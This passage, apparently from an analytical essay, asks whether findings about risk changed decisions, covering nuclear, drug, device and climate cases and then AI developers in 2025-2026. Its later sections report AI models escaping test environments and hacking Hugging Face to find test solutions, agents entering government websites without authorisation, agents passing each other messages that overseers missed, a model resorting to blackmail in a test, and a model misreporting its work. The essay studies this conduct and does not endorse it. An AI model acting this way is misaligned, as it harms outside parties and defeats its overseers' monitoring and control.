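The President's Commission accepted that Three Mile Island would have been a fairly insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. New instructions would have cost almost nothing, so the memo could have been extremely valuable. But people remember this memo because an accident followed. Engineers write many warnings about problems that never cause an accident, and acting on all of them would be expensive.

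It is less clear that acting on the *Reactor Safety Study* would have prevented the accident. Bartel points out that the study did not predict that operators would misread an instrument and turn off pumps as a result. The reactor it analysed was also from a different manufacturer. A regulator who took the study seriously would have had good reason to look harder at small leaks and operator training, but would not have known about this particular mistake.

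The President's Commission found several reasons why such warnings had little effect. Companies applying for a licence only had to analyse what would happen if one system failed, but the accident at Three Mile Island involved two independent failures. If a problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic", and then no single plant had to solve it before receiving a licence. The NRC had also inherited some of the Atomic Energy Commission's enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power. Repeated studies had criticized the NRC, but the President's Commission found very little evidence that it had improved significantly as a result.

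Experience had also made people too confident. After years without evidence that reactors had injured any member of the public, the belief that they were safe enough had become a conviction. That record was weaker evidence than it looked. The United States had 72 working reactors in 1979. If each had run for six years on average, they would have had 432 reactor-years without a serious accident. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.7% per reactor per year (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean a serious accident at one of the country's reactors every two years on average.

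After the accident, the NRC started new research on human error, fires and earthquakes, and investigators called for more risk assessment of the kind Rasmussen had done. By 1982, the NRC's chairman described risk assessment as important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect. The accident would surely have changed the rules even without Rasmussen's study. But the study helped people see what happened as one of a class of accidents that needed attention, and the accident made the study more believable.

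An example with invented percentages shows how one event can do this. Suppose a regulator thinks the study's view, that 80% of meltdowns begin with small leaks, is as likely to be right as the older view, that only 20% do. After one meltdown that begins with a small leak, the regulator should consider the study's view 80% likely.

The NRC took even longer to adopt a rule in response to the team's warning about the loss of electrical power. It did so in 1988, 13 years after the study.

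### How companies respond to a rival's failure

Historical cases have no control group. Economists can better estimate how news affects decisions when many companies receive the same news and it matters more to some than to others. They compare how much each group's behaviour changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) studied what drug companies do when a competitor's drug fails. The failures were in phase II trials, the middle stage of testing in people, according to MIT Sloan's *How can companies learn from competitors’ R&D failures?* Companies were more likely to drop projects that used technology similar to the failed drug's than projects aimed at a similar market.

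This pattern is good evidence that companies were learning. A rival's failure doesn't change any other company's drug, and it removes a competitor, which should make the remaining companies more willing to continue in the same market. A company that drops its project anyway has probably concluded that its own drug is less likely to work than it had thought.

Suppose two companies are testing drugs that act on the body in the same way. This approach has a 50% chance of working at all, and if it does, each drug has a 60% chance of success. A trial costs 20 and a successful drug earns 100. Before either result is known, the second company's drug has a 30% chance of success, so running the trial has an expected payoff of 10. If the first company's drug fails, that chance falls to 17% and the trial would lose about 3 on average, so the second company should not run it. If the first drug succeeds,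 the chance rises to 60% and the expected payoff is 40. Waiting for the first company's result therefore raises the second company's expected payoff from 10 to 12 (ignoring any losses from waiting and any sales lost to the first company).

The gain of 2 is small because the second company still makes mistakes. After the first drug fails, the second company abandons a drug that had a 17% chance of success. Krieger's comparison shows that companies respond to such news, but they may respond too strongly or too weakly. Investors may also withdraw money from every project that uses the failed technology, whatever the company's scientists think. And many drugs fail because they don't help patients enough, so a failure doesn't always reveal a safety problem.

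### Radiation overdoses and new safety technology

In October 2009, journalists began to report that hospitals had given patients too much radiation during computed tomography (CT) scans. The accidents made people more worried about other scanners, although they did not make those scanners more dangerous. This was learning from use, as in Gans's model of adoption, because patients were exposed to the danger before most people knew about it.

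Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, argue that the scare could have reduced demand for scans, which would give manufacturers less reason to develop new machines. It could also have made hospitals willing to pay more for machines that give less radiation, and manufacturers would then have more reason to invent them. Galasso and Luo used patents and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearances to compare radiation devices with other medical devices before and after the scare. They found that the scare led to more inventions that reduced the risk and to more new products.

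News of the overdoses led to more safety research. Manufacturers then made the scanners safer, which benefited even patients who had never heard of the overdoses. Someone who credited this benefit only to the new technology would overlook the news that led manufacturers to develop it.

The comparison can't separate the effect of hospitals' worries from the effect of the regulator's. In the *Online Appendices* (2020), Galasso and Luo show that press coverage rose sharply in 2010 and that the FDA also began to take much longer to approve radiation devices than others. Manufacturers may have added safety features partly to satisfy the FDA. Either way, they were responding to the news, but the reason matters for policy. If hospitals' demand was enough, a government might only have to publish such a finding, but if manufacturers acted because of the FDA, publication would not have been enough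 without a regulator that could withhold approval.

The study also measures the response to a perceived risk, which may have been larger or smaller than the real one. If journalists had greatly exaggerated the danger, the effort manufacturers put into reducing radiation might have done more good elsewhere.

### Liability and the loss of new implants

News of a legal risk had the opposite effect on medical implants, after companies that supplied polymers for them learned that they faced a much greater risk of being sued. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that this greatly reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own polymer patents.

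So the companies that faced the new risk kept inventing, while their customers largely bore the cost. One likely reason is that a supplier can stop selling to implant makers and keep its other customers, while an implant maker may have no substitute for the material. If a supplier earned 1 a year from selling polymer for implants and expected lawsuits to cost 2, it would stop selling, even if the implants were worth 50 a year to patients. (These figures are invented.)

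The suppliers learned how likely they were to be sued, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the next implant would be. Patients gained from the fall in innovation if the implants that nobody developed would have been dangerous, and lost if most would have been safe. The fall in patents doesn't show whether patients gained or lost, but it does show that better-informed companies don't always make decisions that are better for everyone else.

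In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) studied lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. After a lawsuit, the sued company and others that made the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. Introductions of other kinds of device did not fall, and the companies did not patent less. A general fear of being sued would probably have affected other kinds of device too, so the companies seem to have treated each lawsuit as news about one kind of product. Galasso and Luo also examined how the response depended on public information about patients harmed by devices.

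This response is narrower than the one in the implant study. The companies kept inventing but brought fewer of their inventions to market, at least in the categories where someone had sued. They could sell the others later if the risk of lawsuits fell.

The scanner and implant studies suggest that companies respond to news of a risk by making the product safer when they expect to profit from doing so. The scanner makers could design a machine that exposed patients to less radiation and sell it to worried hospitals. A polymer supplier had no similar way to profit from a safer implant, but it could easily leave the market.

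### Estimates of what climate research could be worth

These studies all cover past decisions, but economists have also tried to estimate in advance what better information would be worth. Some of the largest estimates come from climate research. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) reports an estimate by its policy modeller Chris Hope that better information about the transient climate response could be worth $10 trillion. The transient climate response is how much the Earth will have warmed by the time carbon dioxide in the air has gradually doubled.

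In *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems*, Cooke, Wielicki and colleagues (2014) estimated the value of a set of more accurate satellites. They assumed that the world cuts emissions only once people are confident enough that some measure of climate change has passed a critical level. *Economic Value of an Advanced Climate Observing System* sets the required confidence at 90%. More accurate satellites make it possible to separate a trend from natural variation sooner, and their value is the damage the world avoids by acting earlier. *Planning the Climate Observing Systems of the Future* puts the total at about $10 trillion.

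Learning that a risk is small can also be useful. In a follow-up paper, Cooke and colleagues (2015) note that finding out early that the climate was warming slowly could spare the world expensive measures it didn't need.

Such large numbers arise because the cost of delay adds up each year. If each year of delay cost the world $1 trillion, learning the truth ten years sooner would be worth $10 trillion before discounting. The discount rate matters a great deal because much of the damage lies far in the future. Avoiding $100 of damage in 50 years is worth $23 today at a discount rate of 3% a year and only $9 at 5%.

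The estimate depends just as much on the assumption that governments will change course when the measurements give them reason to. If there were only a one-in-twenty chance of that, the satellites would be worth $500 billion instead of $10 trillion. That is probably still far more than they would cost, so they would probably be worth paying for even if governments were unlikely to act on the results.

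The satellites would also be less valuable if governments acted sooner. Many have adopted climate policies without waiting for 90% confidence in any one measurement. If they would have made the same emissions cuts anyway, confirming that the cuts were needed has no value under this method, although it might stop a later government from reversing them.

Both estimates also measure the value of having an answer, which research may take a long time to provide. The best-known measure of the climate's response is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same likely range. In 2021, 42 years after the first estimate, it narrowed the range by half, to between 2.5°C and 4°C.

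For most of that time, the research made people more certain of the range without narrowing it. This is useful if the earlier range was partly guesswork, because a decision-maker who trusts a guess too much can make the same mistake as a developer who trusts a weak test. But someone who expected the range to halve within ten years would have greatly overestimated the research's value. If an answer would be worth $10 trillion and research has a 10% chance of finding it in time, the research is worth $1 trillion on average.

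The width of the range is also only a rough guide to whether people have learned anything useful. Suppose deep cuts in emissions are worth making if climate sensitivity is above 2°C and not otherwise. Raising the bottom of the range from 1.5°C to 2.5°C would then show that the cuts are worth making. Lowering the top from 4.5°C to 4°C would not change that decision, although it might change how much people should spend on adapting.

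### When research leads people away from the truth

New technical information sometimes moves scientists' beliefs further from what later turns out to be the right answer, which can be worse than slow progress. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) call this "negative learning" in *Negative learning and global environmental change*. They think it may have affected policy on the ozone layer, the West Antarctic ice sheet, population and energy use.

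In the early 1980s, new measurements of chemical reactions led scientists to lower their estimates of how much industrial chemicals would deplete the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Then, in 1985, British researchers reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The new measurements may have been more accurate than the old ones, but the models that used them left out important reactions on the surface of cloud particles.

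Good's theorem does not rule this out. It guarantees better decisions on average only if people understand how the evidence came about, and here nobody knew the models were incomplete. Oppenheimer and colleagues simulated the effect for climate change and found that it could lead to mistaken decisions and large welfare losses.

A decision-maker can partly guard against negative learning by allowing for errors that several studies share. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be large or small, and each study gets the answer right 80% of the time. If three independent studies all find that the hazard is small, the chance that it is large falls to 1.5%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all three studies left out the same process, and that this would have led them to find a small hazard whatever its true size. The chance that the hazard is large is then 25%. For many decisions, allowing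 for the shared error would matter more than the result of a fourth study of the same kind.

The recombinant DNA experts partly avoided this mistake by bringing in infection specialists who had not written the original rules. Rasmussen's team did less well. Its members were right about small leaks, but the Lewis committee found that they had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error, any of which could disable several safety systems at once.

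### Who has to act on a finding

In the drug trials, the company that learned of a rival's failure also controlled its own project and would have paid for the next trial. At Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox knew about the operators' mistake, but the plant's owner was legally responsible for training the operators, and the NRC set their examinations. The President's Commission found that the people at both companies who understood the plant best had little contact with those who trained the operators. The engineer's warning was therefore unlikely to reach the people who most needed it.

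Findings about risk also have more influence when someone needs them to make a decision. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend some of their recombinant DNA research while a board of eight citizens studied the risk. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the council then overrode its mayor, who had wanted to halt the work at Harvard, and allowed the research under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. The council had asked for the study and had the power to act on it, so it could not simply ignore the findings. The councillors may also have wanted to avoid a long fight with two powerful universities.

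A regulator can set dates for reconsidering its rules. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends doing this by default for new technologies, because regulators know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing. NIH's experience with its recombinant DNA guidelines suggests that planning for revision can speed it up. The first revision took 30 months. It added a procedure for making further changes, and for the next few years NIH changed the guidelines about every three months. By about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

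Factors other than the procedure also helped. The public had become calmer, NIH's advisory committee now included more people from outside science, and each year of uneventful experiments made the next change easier to defend.

A regulator that responds quickly to new findings will also act quickly on findings that turn out to be wrong. NIH risked fairly little by easing its rules in stages, because it could have tightened them again if an experiment had gone badly. A government that had relaxed its controls on ozone-destroying chemicals in the early 1980s would have had a harder time correcting the mistake, because those chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades.

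## Have findings about AI models changed decisions?

AI models have a much shorter history than reactors or drugs, but since 2025 developers and governments have made several decisions that they attributed to findings about a model. To judge whether a finding mattered, we need to know what it was, whether research or an accident revealed it, what someone then decided, and whether they would probably have decided the same thing without it. Nobody can observe what they would have decided without it, so the best clues are what the decision-maker had planned beforehand, how it treated similar models, and what it gave up by making the decision.

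### Test results that changed a release

In September 2026, OpenAI was days or weeks from launching GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks. It also sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not go ahead with the launch. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes this as a delay, while Mint reports that OpenAI dropped the model and will work on making later ones safer.

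This is probably the clearest case of a test changing a decision, because the company abandoned a planned launch. The test results alone may not have been enough, though. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

Part of the case against GPT-6.1 Astra was that it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but that comparison is only useful if the predecessor was safe enough. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that UK AISI published a study of GPT-6 Astra on the same day. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks on its own initiative significantly more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. If a company compares each model only with the previous one, its standards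 could slip a little each time.

Tests before release can also miss such problems. Earlier that summer, OpenAI let some staff use a model that could work on its own for long periods, and they ran into failures that the company's usual tests had not found. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. OpenAI learned of these failures through use, but the model had few users and the company could switch it off.

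In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. It restricted access because the model, in testing, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability can help defenders find and fix flaws, but it can also help attackers break in. Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require the restriction.

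Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview with OpenAI's initial decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 could do and withheld it as a general precaution, but the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic's tests, by contrast, had found specific flaws. Without those tests, Anthropic would probably have sold Mythos Preview to everyone, as it had its earlier models.

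Early signs during training suggested that this model would be very capable, so before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never done this before. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24. The check didn't change the plan, but a bad result would presumably have delayed staff access.

### Safeguards that a company was already building

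How much tests influenced the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 is less clear. When Anthropic released the model in May 2025, it added stronger protections against theft and against people using the model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but said it could not rule out the need because Opus 4 had done clearly better on important tests than the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

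Anthropic had already started preparing the protections when it released Sonnet 3.7, because it thought a model in the near future might need them. When it announced that it would use them for Opus 4, it called the decision proactive, because it could then improve them before they were needed. The company would probably have adopted them within a model or two whatever Opus 4 had scored. The tests seem to have determined the timing, since Sonnet 3.7 was also tested and Anthropic released it without the protections.

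A test can affect the decision about one model but not about an improved later one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that safeguards cost 1 and would prevent the whole loss of 200 from a dangerous model, so they are worth adding if the chance of danger is above 0.5%. If the chance is 2% before testing, passing the test from the release example lowers it to 0.45%, and the developer can leave the safeguards out. If the chance is 3% for the later model, a pass lowers it only to 0.68%, so the developer should add the safeguards whatever the result.

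OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It gave a "High" biological rating to ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on its own, and added safeguards as a precaution.

In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes the head of research, Aidan Clark, as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI did not publicly attribute the delay to any finding. It was taking time to gather information before making a choice it could not undo, which is consistent with the theory of quasi-option value.

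### Findings that changed nothing at first

Anthropic also reported that Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario, and it released the model anyway. The finding had no value for the decision about release, but it may have been more useful to the people who trained later models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) attributes blackmail by Claude models to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The company thinks later training did not do enough to suppress what the models learned there. Engineers can use this explanation to look for other bad behavior that comes from pretraining.

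The same report describes errors that Anthropic found in its training, monitoring, testing and security while developing Mythos Preview. The company judged that these errors did not pose a significant risk with that model, but that the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable ones. Such a finding is valuable only if the company fixes its methods before it has a more capable model.

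In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause development under certain conditions with public goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. This decision seems to go against its findings. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

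Anthropic eased its safety restrictions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), though it had not found that the danger was smaller. It gave three reasons: its tests gave ambiguous results, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the strictest requirements would be very hard for a single company to meet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told Time it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

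The ambiguity was worst in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it was often unsure whether a model had crossed one, which gave them little reason to do so.

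The same evidence had been enough to justify safeguards on Anthropic's own models because safeguards are relatively cheap. In the earlier example, safeguards that cost 1 were worth adding at a 3% chance of danger. An industry-wide pause that cost 60 and prevented the same loss of 200 would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 30%. So a company can consistently add safeguards because of an ambiguous result without calling for a pause. It is harder to defend promising a pause and then withdrawing the promise when the evidence is ambiguous, since ambiguity was always likely.

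Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. A promise to pause makes a finding more valuable if it ensures that the company will act on the finding. But the promise can also give the company a reason to interpret an uncertain result as falling just below the threshold for pausing. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than two months after it withdrew its promise to pause, so it was still willing to act on a finding, although outsiders had less reason to count on it to do so.

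### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and to several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. It had reduced their safeguards so that the test would show their full abilities. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions to the test. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

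The attack was an accident that happened during research. Good's theorem assumes that evidence is free, but this test harmed a company that had no part in it. So a developer that tests for dangerous abilities also has to count the chance that the test itself will cause harm. In the release example, the test is worth 2.22 at a 2% chance of danger. If it also has a 3% chance of causing a loss of 100, the expected loss is 3, and the test is not worth running until someone has made it safer.

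OpenAI deactivated the prototype and immediately paused work in its research clusters that let advanced models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts estimated that the computing needed to investigate the attack cost OpenAI $4 million to $15 million, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

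OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent.

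The attack almost certainly caused the emergency halt in the research clusters, which came straight after it and more than two weeks before OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow work on a model at that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So OpenAI would probably have slowed Astra even without the attack. The two-week training pause could have come from the attack, the framework, or both.

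Before the attack, UK AISI had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complicated hacking operations in tests. OpenAI wrote that the attack showed these abilities applied in the real world. The attack also exposed a weakness at OpenAI that no test of a model's abilities would have found. The company had been monitoring only the work it considered most risky, and its agents had been leaving each other messages for months without its leaders recognising what this meant.

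OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that an earlier warning, an internal alert in June, did not lead staff to stop the test run, and that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Hindsight makes this warning look clearer than it was, as it does with the engineer's memo before Three Mile Island.

OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security limit, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Suppose an attack does 100 times as much harm as stopping a run, and 1 alert in 50 is real. Stopping after every alert would then do half as much harm as the attacks it prevented, so the new rule would be worthwhile even though 98% of the stops would be for false alarms.

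### Do accidents change more than tests?

An accident can justify a more expensive response than a test result can, because it leaves less doubt. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agents could escape from a test environment and cause a loss of 100. It can add monitoring, which costs 20 and halves the loss, or halt the work, which costs 60 and prevents the loss. At 10%, neither is worthwhile. If a test as accurate as the one in the release example flags the problem, the company's estimate rises to 47%, and monitoring becomes worthwhile but halting does not. If agents escape, the company knows that they can, and halting is the best choice.

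News of accidents also reaches more people than test results do. A developer sees its test results first and can decide whom to tell, but the victim of an attack can announce it, as Hugging Face did. After the attacks that summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow down AI development if necessary. Amodei also signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that followed.

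Nolan also reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI had already paused, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. By early September, both companies were known to have stopped some training. Two developers with similar evidence may reach different conclusions, but these two differed less than their August statements suggested.

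Tests led to some important decisions before any accident did. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before the attack on Hugging Face. It also began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, the month it announced the model's hacking abilities. The timing suggests that the test results were at least part of the reason for the move, although Nolan doesn't say so.

The attack may have changed more decisions than any one test, but only after people were harmed. If OpenAI had made the same changes after the June alert, it might have prevented the attack. A test can therefore be worth more than an accident even if it leads to a smaller response.

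Accidents can also make test results more convincing. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, but that summer's accidents probably made it take those results more seriously. The meltdown at Three Mile Island similarly made Rasmussen's earlier study more believable. Tests, in turn, help people interpret accidents. Without AISI's evidence that hacking ability was rising from one model to the next, OpenAI might have treated the attack as a fault in one test environment.

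### What governments did

Amodei's views on regulation show how one influential person responded to evidence about AI. In 2025, he and Anthropic asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, but not for laws requiring them to pass a test. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the dangers were then too uncertain for anyone to write good rules. He expected disclosure to produce the evidence for better-targeted rules later. Waiting for evidence in this way only works if people act once they have enough of it.

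In that essay, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that the time had come for qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. He called Mythos Preview perhaps the best example of the new evidence of AI's risks, because it had shown that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

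The finding probably changed what Amodei thought he could achieve more than what he believed about AI. By his own account, he had strongly suspected for years that AI would become this powerful, but had struggled to persuade most policymakers and companies. In February, Anthropic complained that the federal government was making little progress on safety. Four months later, with the Mythos Preview results public, Amodei wrote that many policymakers were becoming more willing to act. He may have been too optimistic, and critics would point out that Anthropic had produced the evidence and might benefit from the rules.

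Amodei's proposal also concentrates on deployment, and controls on deployment would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, during a test. The proposal would require companies to secure their models and report incidents promptly, but a government that could only block releases would have had no decision to make until after the attack.

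The US government has been more willing to intervene informally than to pass rules. In early summer 2026, it raised concerns about hacking risks from GPT-5.6, and OpenAI postponed the launch for several weeks, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The concerns presumably caused the delay. But the delay alone did not make the model safe to test. Within days of the July launch date, GPT-5.6 Sol was taking part in the attack on Hugging Face with its safeguards reduced.

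President Trump also issued an executive order on AI in 2026. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step towards a greater role for government, but wanted the government to go further. The order is difficult to link to any particular finding. Members of Congress responded more directly in July, after the attack, by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so this is weaker evidence of a changed decision than a new law would be.

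On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments.

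The incidents therefore seem to have influenced what the accord covers, and they probably explain why it exists. Many of the executives at the meeting had called for a slowdown because of the incidents, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). But the president still did not accept binding rules. On the same day, he promised not to limit AI development, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

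Governments outside the United States had less chance to respond because they learned of some incidents late. OpenAI's agents had also entered Australian government websites without authorisation. AFP reports that the company apologised in September and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings with the Australian agencies sooner.

### Were the decisions already made?

The last column of the table gives an estimate of what would have happened without each finding. A reader who trusts the companies less might change several of these estimates.

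| Case | What revealed the problem | Decision | Same decision without the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests that could not rule out help with weapons | Release with stronger safeguards | Probably, but for a later model |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A test in which the model resorted to blackmail | Release anyway | Yes |
| Anthropic's safety policy, February 2026 | Ambiguous tests, along with competition and politics | Drop the promise to pause | Probably |
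| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tests of hacking ability | Restrict the model to selected partners | Probably not |
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | The same tests | Ask for mandatory testing | Probably, but later |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | An accident during a test | Halt risky research work at OpenAI | No |
| Astra, August 2026 | Preliminary evidence of Critical hacking ability | Slow development and tighten security | Probably not |
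| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests of honesty and obedience to limits | Cancel the launch | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Mainly accidents during tests | Agree to voluntary controls | Probably not, but rules would have been voluntary anyway |

None of this evidence comes from a survey, an experiment or a study of share prices, so it can't show how much a typical finding changes what people do. Krieger could compare many drug companies that received the same news, but there are only a few AI developers, and they influence each other. Investors' reactions to the attack on Hugging Face would also be hard to measure, because OpenAI was not yet publicly traded. Economists could study its rivals' share prices instead. But those might fall because investors expected stricter rules, or rise because they expected OpenAI to lose customers, and the two effects could cancel out.

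Experiments could help show whether findings about AI models change decisions. For example, researchers could give some business customers a system card that included an alarming finding, give others the same card without it, and ask which model they would buy. This would isolate the effect of the finding, although people don't always buy what they say they would.

A sceptic could argue that companies and governments do what suits them and then cite whatever findings support it. Anthropic was already building the safeguards for Opus 4 when it tested the model. Amodei had worried about these dangers long before Mythos Preview, and Trump opposed binding rules before and after the accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan describes them as competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers.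 *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026), a post on the personal blog Notes by Lex, raises the suspicion that some warnings about AI hacking are marketing, although it treats Hugging Face's own disclosure as genuine.

The argument is right about some of these cases, but a finding can be useful even when the developer has already planned its response. In the release example, the developer decides before the test to hold back any model that fails, but it needs the result to carry out that plan. OpenAI's framework worked this way for Astra. The company had decided years earlier what it would do at the Critical level, but it needed evidence about the model to know that Astra might have reached that level.

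Some of these decisions also required significant sacrifices. OpenAI gave up a launch just before a conference where it had often announced new products. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was still holding back many Astra and hacking-related research projects until they met a tougher security standard. Anthropic kept its most capable model from most of its customers. A company that only wanted to look careful could have done so with smaller sacrifices, although a large gain in reputation might have made up for some of the losses.

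The sceptic's case is strongest where decision-makers followed their own interests against the evidence. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it was becoming less able to show that its models were safe. The accidents before the White House accord gave the president a reason to consider binding rules, but he kept his existing position.

A finding can be worth having even if it probably didn't change the decision. Suppose a test leads a company to hold back a model that would have caused a loss of 200, but there was an 80% chance that the company would have held it back anyway. The test still saved an expected 40, so it was worth running if it cost less than that.
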